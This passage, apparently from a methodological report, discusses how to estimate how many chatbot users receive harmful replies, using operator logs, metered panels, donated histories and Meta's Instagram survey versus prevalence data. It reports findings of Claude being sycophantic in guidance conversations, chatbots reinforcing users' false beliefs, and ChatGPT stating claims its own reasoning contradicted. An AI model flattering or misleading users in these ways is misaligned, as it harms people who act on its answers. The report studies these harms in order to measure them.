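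False alarms by the larger model are a more serious concern. One person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model matched 74% of the 350 grades exactly. The test set deliberately included many severe cases, so it is useful for checking whether the model recognizes them but provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic. Even if all 50 conversations had been harmless and the model had graded none of them as severe, the rule of three would still allow a false-positive rate of up to 6%. A rate of 1% among the 110,233 conversations would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the model found in total.

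The true rate could therefore be far below one in 1,300, or above it if the model missed many cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as highly precise estimates. If people read a random 200 of the 1,140 conversations, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within about seven percentage points, but Anthropic would need the users' permission to read them.

Users' ratings can't replace this check, since users tended to approve of conversations with more potential for harm. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had written, and often regretted it. But approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it.

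The rated conversations are also the only evidence on how the problem has changed over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it, or different people may have started rating conversations.

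### Why a sample of conversations doesn't give a share of users

Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations from the same user, so the 1,140 severe cases could have come from 1,140 people or far fewer.

Anthropic's later study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) went partway towards a count of users. It filtered a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. In about 38,000 of those, the user asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, meaning that it agreed with or praised the user too readily. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

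Nine percent of 38,000 is about 3,400 people, or one in 190 sampled users. If the classifier was right, at least that many received a sycophantic reply to a request for guidance. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers looked at only one conversation per person, and someone who had 40 conversations in those two months could have received such a reply in any of the other 39.

The one-in-190 figure doesn't apply to all Claude users either. In a small random sample of conversations, someone who had 100 conversations is about 100 times as likely to appear as someone who had one. Keeping one conversation per person removes the duplicates but still leaves heavy users overrepresented.

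A better method is to draw a random sample of users and then classify every conversation they had in the period. This requires linking conversations to accounts, which OpenAI must have done in some form to calculate its percentages of weekly users.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the company counts users rather than conversations, because each conversation is another chance for the classifier to flag a user by mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, someone with 20 conversations a week has a 2% chance of at least one false flag. If one in 1,300 conversations is actually harmful, only 1.5% of such users would have a harmful conversation that week, so more than half of the flagged users would be false alarms. Before the company publishes the share of users affected, labellers should check a sample of flagged users by reading all of each person's flagged conversations.

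### What the logs leave out

Companies exclude some conversations from their studies, and other conversations never reach the logs. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise and conversations with file attachments. They also left out the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own apps. Anthropic says it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR run their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations from its logs, and that it also excluded API and business customers.

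These omissions could bias the estimate in either direction. Business users may mostly ask about spreadsheets, while people may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive. If the excluded conversations make up 30% of the total and have twice the rate of harmful replies, the overall rate is 1.3 times the measured one. If they have ten times the rate, the overall rate is 3.7 times the measured one. A company could help by publishing how many conversations it excluded and why, even if it can't read them.

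Users may also delete a conversation before the company draws its sample. People seem more likely to delete conversations that embarrassed or upset them, so a sample drawn at the end of the month could miss some of the worst cases. Sampling every day would reduce this loss, if the privacy policy allows it.

In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from family or a professional. But Anthropic points out that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Operators also can't reliably identify children from logs.

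An operator's logs also lack users' conversations with rival chatbots, even when those conversations are part of the same problem. Sharma and colleagues describe users with grandiose beliefs about themselves who often cited replies from other AI systems as further evidence. If ChatGPT encouraged such a belief and Claude then confirmed it, each company would have a record of only one of the two conversations.

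## Metering a sample of consenting users

A company's logs cover only its own service, and outsiders can study them only if the company agrees. Researchers can avoid both limits by recruiting a panel and recording its members' AI use with their consent. They can then follow the same person from ChatGPT to Claude and link that use to the age and sex the person reported.

Researchers can record users' conversations or activity in three main ways. A browser extension can copy a conversation, including the replies, as the page displays it. A device meter logs which websites or apps a phone or computer opens, often by sending its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), but it usually doesn't capture what a chatbot wrote. In a donated export, users download their chat history from the company and upload it to the researchers. ChatGPT has an export feature, and the European Union's data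 protection law, GDPR, gives people a right to a copy of their data.

### Pew's 900 metered adults

Pew bought the March 2025 web browsing records of 900 American adults, about 2.5 million page visits. The 900 belonged to a probability panel run by the polling company Ipsos and had installed an app called RealityMeter (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025, *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*). They came from a group of 1,254 metered members who had answered a Pew survey in November 2023. By March 2025, 1,102 were still active in the metered panel, 992 agreed to let Ipsos share their individual data, and 900 were active that month. Pew therefore kept 72% of a group that had already accepted a meter, a figure that leaves out everyone who had refused one earlier.

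In that month, 13% of the adults visited the website of a chatbot or another AI tool, and 58% made at least one Google search that produced an AI-written summary. These figures show how many people used an AI system in a browser, but not whether any of them received a harmful output. The meter supplied web addresses and times, and Pew's software visited those addresses in April to collect the page contents. The software couldn't get past login screens, so it retrieved no conversations. Pew also collected the search summaries in April, so a summary that gave someone the wrong dose of a medicine in March may have changed by then.

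### Donated chat histories

Conversation exports contain the model's replies. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users recruited through Prolific. ChatGPT accounted for 310 of the users and 84% of the conversations. Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had about 100 users each.

The study was about how chatbots search the web, so it did not count harmful outputs. Its closest result is about accuracy. When ChatGPT had searched the web, the claims in its answers that no retrieved page supported scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. Amani and colleagues did not report how many users received a false claim that could have hurt them.

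Researchers could use the same histories to estimate how common some harmful replies are. The histories contain 690,754 ChatGPT replies, about as many as OpenAI's sample from March 2026, so they might include a similar number that give unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, about 26. Many of the replies came from older models, so the real number could be quite different. But 310 users are too few to estimate reach for something this rare.

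The study also doesn't show how much harm people encounter across several chatbots. The four groups of users add up to the total of 613, so either nobody donated conversations from two services or the total counts those people twice. Other researchers can't easily check which, because the team will not share the conversations and plans to delete them within three years of finishing.

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) came much closer to counting affected users. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online jobs. The users donated 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the health replies from 1 to 7 for safety, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any reply scored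 3 or lower. Depending on the country, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk, but 52% to 62% of users had at least one.

Those users are the 754 who had asked about health. Among all 1,252 donors, the share was roughly a third. The share covers up to three years of use, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's weekly figures. But the conversations are dated, so the researchers could calculate the share for any week or month.

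The 754 people had an average of 21 health conversations each, including between four and five high-risk ones. If everyone had had 21 and every conversation had carried the same risk, more than 99% of them would have had at least one high-risk conversation. The actual share was much lower, so the high-risk conversations were concentrated among fewer people, who averaged about eight each. This must be partly because some people asked about health far more often than others.

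"High-risk" is a broad category that includes replies scored 3, or somewhat unsafe. One of the two most common faults was failing to send the user to a professional. One of the researchers read 128 of the flagged conversations and found a concrete fault in every one, which suggests that false alarms were rare, but the researcher knew that the model had flagged them. Even a 2% false-positive rate would wrongly flag at least one conversation for about a third of people with 21 harmless health conversations. Nobody checked how many unsafe replies the model had missed.

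With a user's complete history, researchers can also judge how risky a reply was for that particular person. Advice to fast may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore had Gemini rescore some conversations using a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier ones. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations first scored as low-risk became high-risk. This part of the study covered only 427 users, whose conversations were already riskier than average.

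### Viewers who forgot the button

Television meters also produced errors. MediaPost describes how Nielsen checked its people meters by telephoning households while the television was on and asking who was watching. About 10% of households were recording their viewing wrongly. Some people pressed the button when they weren't watching, but more forgot to press it when they were, so the meters understated viewing by a net 8%. Nielsen had found similar error rates in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

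The errors grew with the size of the audience. Compliance was 93% with one viewer, in the high 80s with two, and in the 70s with four or more.

An AI meter doesn't need a button, but on a shared laptop it can record a child's conversation as a parent's, as operator logs do with a shared account. An 8% error would be minor in an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two or more for other reasons. Confusing parents with children is more serious if the purpose is to estimate harm to minors. The software could ask who is typing at the start of each conversation, but that would keep reminding people of the recording.

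Researchers could also copy Nielsen's check by messaging panel members at random times to ask whether they have just used a chatbot, and on which device. John Grono, an audience researcher, commented under the MediaPost article that such calls in Australia also found unmetered television sets.

### Phones, apps and second browsers

Unmetered devices are a much bigger problem online. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) studied commercial web-tracking panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy and found that more than 70% of participants also went online with a device or browser that the meter did not cover. The number and type of devices people used affected coverage more than their personal characteristics did. Weighting by age and sex would therefore do little to correct the gap, and researchers should ask each panel member what devices they have.

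Pew Research Center had already found that a meter can miss a lot. In its 2020 report *The promise and pitfalls of using passive data*, trackers from RealityMine, the company behind RealityMeter, recorded 13% of participants visiting Fox News online in a month. The measurement company Comscore, which combines a panel with code placed on websites and in apps, put the figure at 41% of online adults. In Pew's survey, 31% of adults said they had visited in the past *week*. Pew concluded that the survey probably overstated news use, but that the meter's gaps were the larger problem for measuring people's whole news diet.

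The 2025 data covered only web browsers, so like the browser histories in Dolan's account, they missed anyone who used ChatGPT through its phone app. They also missed most work computers. If someone has 20 conversations a week, the meter covers ten of them, and the risk is the same on every device, measured reach for a rare output would be about half of true reach. But the risk probably differs between devices, because people may ask about spreadsheets on a laptop and about their marriage on a phone. In that case, a laptop meter would miss well over half of the harmful replies.

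A donated export avoids most of this problem, since it normally includes conversations from every device where the user was logged in. It still misses second accounts, and it misses conversations with other companies' chatbots unless the user donates those histories too.

### People who refuse

The Council for Research Excellence, a group of Nielsen clients that Nielsen funds, spent $2.1 million studying how people who refuse to take part in ratings panels differ from those who agree. *Measuring the Unmeasured Television Viewer*, by Miller and Shagrin, describes how researchers sent a 100-item questionnaire to households that had accepted or refused a people meter. They got answers from 95% of the households that had accepted and 62% of those that had refused. The refusing households had higher incomes, fewer members and more televisions. Their household viewing was higher between 8 and 11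 p.m., but individual viewing did not differ at any time of day.

People who failed to complete a paper diary were a different group, who tended to be younger, had more children and were more likely to be Black or to rent their homes. A diary survey and a metered panel can therefore be unrepresentative in different ways and produce different results. Poynter (2013) quotes Nielsen's chief methodologist, Michael Link, as saying that the real remedy is to recruit better at the start rather than adjust the statistics afterwards.

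The dispute over Arbitron's portable meters was largely about recruitment. *Impact of Arbitron Audience Ratings Measurements on Radio Broadcasters* (2009), a notice from the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes the broadcasters' objections. They said homes with no landline made up only 5% to 6% of the panel, although 18% to 19% of Hispanic and Black households had no landline. They also said that the meter samples were 66% smaller than the diary samples and that young people from minorities didn't like carrying a visible device.

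Arbitron insisted that its panels represented Black and Hispanic listeners well. It also pointed out that ratings had at first fallen for some formats aimed at other listeners, such as talk and Christian radio (Arbitron, 2012). That suggests the make-up of the panels did not fully explain the declines, though Arbitron had an interest in saying so. For an AI panel, the equivalent of a home without a landline may be a person who uses chatbots only through phone apps.

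Many people decline to donate their digital records. In a study of more than 900 German Facebook users by Keusch and colleagues, about 80% said they were willing to donate their data, but only 27% of all participants did. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and adds that donation rates differ between platforms, with TikTok users less likely to finish donating than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. A comparison of two chatbots could therefore reflect differences in who donates. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,131 Character.AI users answered a survey and 237 of them (21%) provided chat histories.

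A study's entry rules can make its sample less representative. Nearly all the ChatGPT users in the 613-user study came from an earlier study, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This rule made sense for studying how people's use changes over time. But weighting can't make up for a sample with no light users, so these histories can't be used to estimate reach among all ChatGPT users.

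### Embarrassing chats and the effect of being watched

People who agree to take part may still withhold some of their data. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and that they rated it more sensitive than the contents of their emails. Zhao and colleagues' donation system, CANDOR, lets participants choose which services, types of data and periods to contribute. This is good for privacy, but it also lets someone leave out the month when they were most unwell.

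Evidence on how much people hold back is weak. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages as toxic in *ShareChat*, which consists of conversations that users had chosen to make public, and 6.05% in WildChat, whose users had agreed in advance to have everything recorded. Self-censorship may explain little of this gap, because a third dataset, also recorded with advance consent, had a rate of 3.08%, and the datasets also differ in their users and chatbots.

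People who know they are being recorded may avoid certain subjects or, as in a diary study, try to provoke a bad reply. Karnam and colleagues argue that donated histories avoid this problem, since people had the conversations before they knew a researcher would read them. However, users can delete a conversation before they export the rest, whereas a live meter would already have recorded it. Exports also miss people who have died or who closed their accounts after a bad experience.

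A panel could ask each new member to donate the previous three months of conversations and then install the meter. If the number of conversations about health or relationships dropped sharply in the first week, the meter was probably changing people's behavior. If the number rose and stayed high, people may have deleted some of the older conversations before donating them.

Neither method helps with people who refuse altogether because of what their conversations contain. If affected users are half as likely to join as everyone else, measured reach will be about half of true reach, no matter how large the panel is.

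### How large the panel has to be

If a harmful output reaches 0.15% of users a week, a panel of 900 users would include an average of 900 × 0.0015 = 1.35 cases a week, and the chance of finding none in a given week is 0.9985^900, or 26%. The 0.15% rate matches OpenAI's 2025 figure for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the rate for a specific harmful reply could be much lower.

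The relative standard error is the typical sampling error as a percentage of the estimate. For rare events it is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of cases.

| Users in the panel | Expected cases in a week | Chance of no cases | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1.35 | 26% | 86% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 0.06% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 15 | Almost zero | 26% |
| 50,000 | 75 | Almost zero | 12% |

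With 50,000 users, the 95% range would run from about 0.12% to 0.18%, which is precise enough for most purposes. With 900 users, a researcher who found one case could not tell a reach of 0.15% from one of 0.03% or 0.5%.

All of these panel members must use the AI system. Only about 117 of Pew's 900 adults visited an AI tool's website during the month, and a group that small would have an average of 0.18 cases in a week.

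As with surveys, separate estimates for each company need more people. Based on the February 2026 Pew survey, about 12% of American chatbot users use Claude, so a panel of 50,000 chatbot users would include about 6,000 Claude users. If the weekly reach were 0.15% for Claude too, there would be nine cases among them, with a relative standard error of 33%. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Robb and Mann's survey, the relative standard error for the whole panel of 50,000 would rise from 12% to 16%.

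A panel of 50,000 would be expensive, but not prohibitively so. Karnam and colleagues paid each participant $2 for a survey and $5 for their conversations. At those rates, 50,000 people would cost $350,000, before recruitment fees and analysis, though people in a probability panel would likely want more than $7 each. If 27% of the people invited completed the donation, as in the German study, researchers would have to invite about 190,000.

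The classifier has to be very accurate even with a panel this large. If each of the 50,000 people had 20 conversations a week, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false alarms, more than the 75 real cases. But a person could read all the flagged conversations in a few days, and the panel members would already have consented, which is an advantage over operator logs.

### Watching for longer and choosing riskier users

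A small panel can collect more cases if it runs longer. Over a year, 900 users at a weekly reach of 0.15% would have about 70 user-weeks with an exposure. If everyone ran the same risk, these would involve about 68 different people. But if exposures were as concentrated as in the earlier example (k = 0.01), they would involve only about 20. The relative standard error would be at least 22%, because repeated exposures of the same person add little information about how many other people are affected.

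Many users have a year or more of stored conversations, so exports can cover a long period immediately. A live panel would take a year to collect a year of data, and it would lose members during that time, with the same risk of bias as in a diary study. A year of data also averages over several models, so it may not reflect the chatbot people are using now.

The alternative is to recruit more of the people who are most likely to be exposed, such as heavy users or people with a history of mental illness, and then give them less weight in the estimate. Suppose 10% of users have a weekly risk of 1.2% and the other 90% have a risk of 0.033%, for an average of 0.15%. A simple random sample of 10,000 users would contain 15 cases on average. A sample with 5,000 people from each group would contain about 62.

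This lowers the relative standard error only from 26% to 19%, about what a simple random sample of 19,000 would give. The improvement is not larger because only two of the 62 cases would come from the low-risk group, and after weighting, each counts nine times as much as a case from the high-risk group. The larger benefit is that researchers would have 60 cases from the high-risk group to study in detail.

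To recruit this way, researchers have to know who is at risk before the recording starts. Many panels have data on their members' health and internet use, and researchers could use a short survey to ask how many chatbot conversations each member had in the past week. Some people will be in the wrong group because they misjudge their own use or become ill later. This reduces the gain in precision, but it doesn't bias the estimate as long as researchers weight the results by the original groups.

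Recruiting people because they are vulnerable also creates obligations towards them. Someone in a psychotic episode may not be able to give valid consent, and a live meter may record a person planning to attempt suicide that evening. Researchers who download the data only once a month would find out too late to help. They should decide before recruitment whether anyone will monitor the conversations as they arrive, and tell panel members what they decided.

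## Why reports and logs disagree

In the summer of 2021, 6.7% of surveyed Instagram users told Meta that they had seen self-harm on the app in the past seven days. For July to September of that year, Meta published an estimate that less than 0.05% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. The State of Tennessee cites both figures in a complaint against Meta and argues that the second misled the public. Because Meta measured the same service both ways at about the same time, Instagram is the best-documented case of a survey and a log count that seem to contradict each other.

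### What Instagram asked its users

The survey, called BEEF ("Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework"), ran from 27 June to 8 July 2021. Instagram (2024), a slide deck that became public as a court exhibit, explains the method. Instagram asked each user in a random sample about five issues, picked at random from a list of 22. For each issue, users could answer that it had come up in the last seven days, earlier, or not at all.

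In total, 51.6% reported at least one issue from the past seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director whose team at Instagram created the framework, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about the result that October. In the email, reproduced in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Béjar, 2023), he described the figure as the share of users with "a bad or harmful experience". But the 22 issues included crashes, too many ads and posts that too few people saw. Among users Instagram didn't class as creators, 25.7% reported the last of these.

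The 51.6% figure also depends on the number of questions. If answers to different questions were unrelated, asking everyone about all 22 issues would have raised it to at least 96%. People who report one issue are probably more likely to report another, so the increase would have been smaller, but the figure would still have been well above 51.6%. The results for single issues are much more useful.

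Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey. This mainly affects the results by age, because Instagram asked for age last. People who reported an issue had to answer follow-up questions before reaching the age question, which gave them more chances to quit, so the reported rates by age may be somewhat too low.

The age results in Béjar's email had a larger problem. He wrote that 21.8% of users aged 13 to 15 had been the target of bullying in the past week and that 24.4% had received unwanted advances. He later explained that these were percentages of the teenagers who had reported at least one issue. Among all surveyed 13- to 15-year-olds, the figures were 10.8% and 13.0%. Facebook had to make a similar clarification about an earlier survey. The widely quoted finding that Instagram made about 30% of teenage girls feel worse about their bodies applied only to girls who had first reported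 body image problems.

### The case against Meta's definitions

Meta calls the share of views that break its rules *prevalence*. The table compares it with the survey results.

| Issue | Share of views that broke the rules | Users who reported the issue in the past 7 days | Weekly views needed for equal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Less than 0.05% | 6.7% | At least 140 |
| Bullying of someone else | 0.05–0.06% | 28.3% | 600 |
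| Hate speech or discrimination | 0.10–0.11% | 19.3% | 200 |

The first two rows come from the Tennessee complaint. The hate speech figures, reported by Social Media Today, are less closely matched because the 19.3% comes from an older Meta survey, TRIPS, in May 2020, while the prevalence figure is for Meta's platforms in general. BEEF also covered hate. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Afridaynews, reports that 26% of users under 16 had witnessed hostility based on someone's identity in the past week.

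Béjar argued that Meta's prevalence figures differed from the survey results because Meta's definitions left out most of what upset people. When his 16-year-old daughter posted about cars, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen." The comment deeply upset her, but Béjar considered it far from a violation of Meta's rules. He suggested that enforcing the rules might address only a single-digit percentage of what was harming users. By his figures, 1% of people with a bad experience reported it to Instagram, and Instagram took the content down in 2% of those cases.

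Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that the two measures conflicted and said the company acts on both, according to Afridaynews. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026).

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Prevalence is the share of views that break a rule, while the survey measured the share of users who saw at least one harmful post. The two figures should therefore differ even if Meta and its users agreed about every post. Suppose that 0.05% of views break a rule and that a user has 2,000 views a week, or about 290 a day. If every view carries the same risk, the user's chance of seeing at least one rule-breaking post in a week is 1 − 0.9995^2,000, or 63%. That is more than nine times the share of users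 who reported seeing self-harm.

The last column of the table reverses the calculation. If every view carried the same risk, a user would need only about 600 views a week to have a 28.3% chance of seeing bullying that broke the rules. Many users must see far more posts than that.

Users are unlikely to face equal risk, because Instagram chooses posts for each user based partly on what that person has looked at before. The negative binomial formula, which allows for unequal risk, matches the survey's figures at 2,000 views a week if k is about 0.017 for self-harm (6.7%) and about 0.16 for bullying (28.3%). The smaller k for self-harm would mean that it is concentrated among fewer users than bullying. That seems plausible, so uneven exposure could account for the whole gap.

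The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence that Meta's definitions were too narrow. Béjar had better evidence in a 2018 Facebook study among the documents, which found that users rated borderline content just as harmful as content that broke the rules. The study and the comment about the kitchen show that the rules missed things that hurt people, but not how much of the difference between 0.05% and 6.7% came from the rules.

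The same arithmetic weakens Tennessee's claim that the survey proved the published figures wrong. The complaint describes prevalence as the percentage of posted content that Meta removes, but the figures it quotes are percentages of views. Its broader point still holds, because a parent who took 0.05% to be the chance of a child seeing self-harm content in a given week would be badly misled.

### Definitions, private messages and mistaken answers

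Some of the remaining differences raise the survey figure and others lower it.

The survey's definitions were broad. Its bullying question covered insults, disrespect and exclusion, but few companies would remove a post for disrespect. Meta also objected that the survey had not precisely defined "unwanted advances", according to Afridaynews. The obvious way to measure the effect of definitions is to ask respondents which post they mean and have a reviewer check it against the rules. Béjar wrote in his email that nobody at Meta knew what share of the content that users experienced as harassment or racism broke the rules. An internal guide to TRIPS from about that time listed tracing answers to specific pieces of content as a goal for the next two years.

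Reviewing the posts can also show that users apply a label too freely. In the early 2010s, Facebook and researchers from Yale examined posts that young teenagers had reported to the company. The posts reported as threats included harassment, but also bad photos, screenshots and spam. These reports were complaints rather than survey answers, and teenagers may have clicked whichever option seemed most likely to get a photo removed.

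A measure based on views of posts would miss harm in private messages, which is a large omission for some issues. Of the BEEF respondents who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened in a direct message or chat. Overall, 11.9% of respondents reported unwanted advances, so only about 3.7% received them solely in other parts of the app. By contrast, of those who had seen self-harm, 31.9% said they saw it in the feed or stories and 12.6% in comments.

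Unnoticed exposure lowers the survey figure. People scroll past posts without taking them in, and a view counts towards prevalence whether or not the user remembers it. The wording of a question can also lower the figure. BEEF's question covered violent images "that bothered you", so someone who had seen one and didn't mind it should have answered no.

False reports raise the survey figure. According to the TRIPS guide, Meta offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" to keep people from reporting older experiences as recent. People who carelessly say yes to everything can have added at most about 4 percentage points to the figure for any problem, because the least common problems on the TRIPS dashboard in early 2021 had a reach of under 4%.

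If the survey had a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the 6.7% who reported seeing self-harm content would correspond to a true share of 8.1%. With a false-positive rate of 4%, the true share would be 4.8%. These error rates are assumptions, but errors of this size would change the estimate much less than converting views to users does.

An experiment inside BEEF suggests that the survey answers contained real information, although Mosseri was right that surveys have problems. Instagram compared ordinary users with users who had not received the changes its safety teams made in the first half of 2021. Ordinary users were significantly less likely to report seeing violent images that bothered them. They were also more worried about how Instagram used their data, so they weren't simply more satisfied with everything. If the answers had been mostly noise, Instagram would have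 been unlikely to find either difference.

### Teenagers' reports and OpenAI's logs

The gap between the teen chatbot survey and OpenAI's logs shrinks in the same way. The survey's 47.1% covers any of 13 kinds of bad interaction, so the first step is to choose the kind closest to something OpenAI counts. That is probably exposure to suicidal messages, which 13.0% reported. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users is a poor match because it describes what users wrote. The company's later estimate, that 3.7 per 100,000 replies gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, is a closer match.

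The next step is to convert replies into users. The table does this for people who receive 100 replies a week.

| Measure | Estimate from OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|
| Share of replies | 0.0037% |
| Share of users in one week, equal risk | 0.37% |
| Share of users in one year, equal risk | 17.5% |
| Share of users in one year, k = 0.115 | 10.7% |
| Share of users in one year, k = 0.01 | 3.0% |

The survey's figure of 13.0% is about 3,500 times the share of replies, but only 35 times the weekly share of users. Over a year, the estimate from the logs could be higher or lower than the survey's. The survey's period is unknown, so a year may be the wrong one to use. The estimate also depends on how many replies users receive, and at 20 a week instead of 100, the yearly share with equal risk would be 3.8%.

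The survey figure is also uncertain. Careless answers could account for up to 9 of the 13 percentage points, which leaves a range of about 4% to 13%. The yearly estimates in the table run from 3% to 17.5%. The ranges overlap, but this does little to validate either method, because ranges that wide are compatible with very different levels of harm.

Some differences can't be quantified with the published data. The teenagers used many companies' chatbots, probably in spring 2025, while OpenAI's rate covers users of all ages and a single model in March 2026. A teenager might also count a crisis-line message or a suicidal character in a role-play as a suicidal message, whereas OpenAI's graders were looking for the narrower category of unsafe help.

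Other survey items have no close equivalent in the logs. Nearly a third of the teenagers said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable. A classifier could find every request for personal information, but the user's discomfort often won't appear in the conversation.

OpenAI's low rate and the teenagers' survey answers could both be accurate. Bad replies at that rate can still reach many users over a year. The survey also covered other chatbots and a broader category, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's graders missed most of the bad replies. To refute one source with the other, researchers would need the same definition, period and population for both, as well as the error rates.

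### Which differences can be measured

Differences in unit and period are the easiest to remove. A company can calculate what share of its users were exposed in the past seven days or four weeks, and researchers can ask survey respondents about the same period.

Differences in coverage are a little harder to measure. A survey can ask which service or part of an app was involved, as BEEF did, and researchers can then exclude reports about those the logs don't cover. This relies on people remembering where something happened, which is probably easier than remembering how often it happened.

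Reviewers can measure the effect of a definition by labeling the same conversations twice, once by the company's rules and once by the wording of the survey question. If 50 of 10,000 conversations fit the company's definition and 200 fit the survey's, the broader wording alone accounts for a factor of four. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) includes a report by independent accountants on its enforcement metrics, but checking a company's calculations wouldn't reveal this difference, because they can be correct even when the definition is too narrow.

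Researchers can measure missed exposures and false reports only if they have survey answers and logs from the same people. Comparing totals isn't enough, because if 5% of users report an exposure and the logs also show exposures for 5%, the two groups may be the same people or entirely different ones.

More data can't resolve the part of the gap that comes from disagreement about what is harmful. Reviewers might find that 40% of the conversations users complained about were acceptable under the company's rules. That would measure how often users disagree with the rules, but someone would still have to decide whether to change them. Béjar thought the person who had the experience should be "the source of truth" about it. This principle is reasonable for harassment but works badly for medical advice, because a patient may be pleased with a dangerous answer.

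### Survey answers linked to the same users' conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked survey answers to conversations to study emotional use of ChatGPT, particularly in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

In November 2024, OpenAI used a pop-up on the ChatGPT website to invite two groups of voice users to answer 11 questions. One group was "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, and the other was a random sample of voice users. OpenAI received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. It linked the answers to internal user identifiers and ran automated classifiers on transcripts of the respondents' voice conversations, without anyone reading the transcripts.

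The direct comparison covers only about 400 people, because participants had to complete the survey and have more than 80% of their conversations in English. They seem to have come from the power users. Their answers about friendship with ChatGPT broadly matched their behavior. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" had more conversations in which they expressed affection, attributed human qualities to ChatGPT or sought support. ChatGPT also tended to use pet names with them more often.

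The survey and the conversation logs agreed less well about the difference between groups. In the survey, power users and the random sample gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, while the random sample was slightly more likely to report using it for casual conversation. But in the logs, power users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. This may be because heavy users judge themselves by what has become normal for them, or because the people who answered the survey differed from those who ignored the pop-up.

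The second study was a randomized trial run with MIT. The researchers gave participants ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and compared their questionnaires with 31,857 conversations. People who said they were lonelier at the start or who socialized less triggered the classifiers more often. But the researchers found no similar pattern for people who started with higher scores for emotional dependence or problematic use of the chatbot.

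This failure matters because dependence and problematic use are much closer to what a regulator would call harm than loneliness is. The sources did agree when the researchers grouped people by time spent using ChatGPT. The heaviest users triggered the classifiers more often and also reported more dependence and problematic use by the end.

Phang and colleagues conclude that the classifier results fit the survey answers. This is fair for averages, but it doesn't show how reliably people report a harmful reply. The survey asked about attitudes such as friendship, which last for months, while a harmful reply may be a single event. Of the 20 more specific classifiers, 12 covered the user's messages and only six covered ChatGPT's. The study therefore gives neither a sensitivity nor a false-positive rate for a question such as "Did a chatbot encourage you to hurt yourself?"

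The survey sample was also unusual because people chose whether to answer and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. Phang and colleagues point out that long conversations give the classifiers more chances to raise a false alarm, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for this bias.

The logs did give useful evidence on concentration. Among about 6,000 power users, most triggered a given classifier in almost none of their conversations, while a few triggered it in more than half. If harmful replies are as unevenly spread, the table's small-k rows are more accurate than its equal-risk rows.

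### Harms that users miss and harms that logs miss

Some harmful replies are almost impossible for users to report because nothing about them seems wrong, as when ChatGPT presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. If users each received 100 replies a week and faced equal risk, about 28% of them would get such a reply each week at the rate OpenAI's graders found. The graders could compare the answer with the model's reasoning, but a user who reads only a confident answer has no warning. People notice some errors, especially about subjects they know well or when a mistake has quick consequences, such as code that won't run.

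Users also have trouble noticing omissions, such as the failures to refer them to a professional in the donated health conversations. A patient who doesn't know that a symptom is serious won't notice that this advice is missing, so a survey question about dangerous health advice would probably miss many of these cases.

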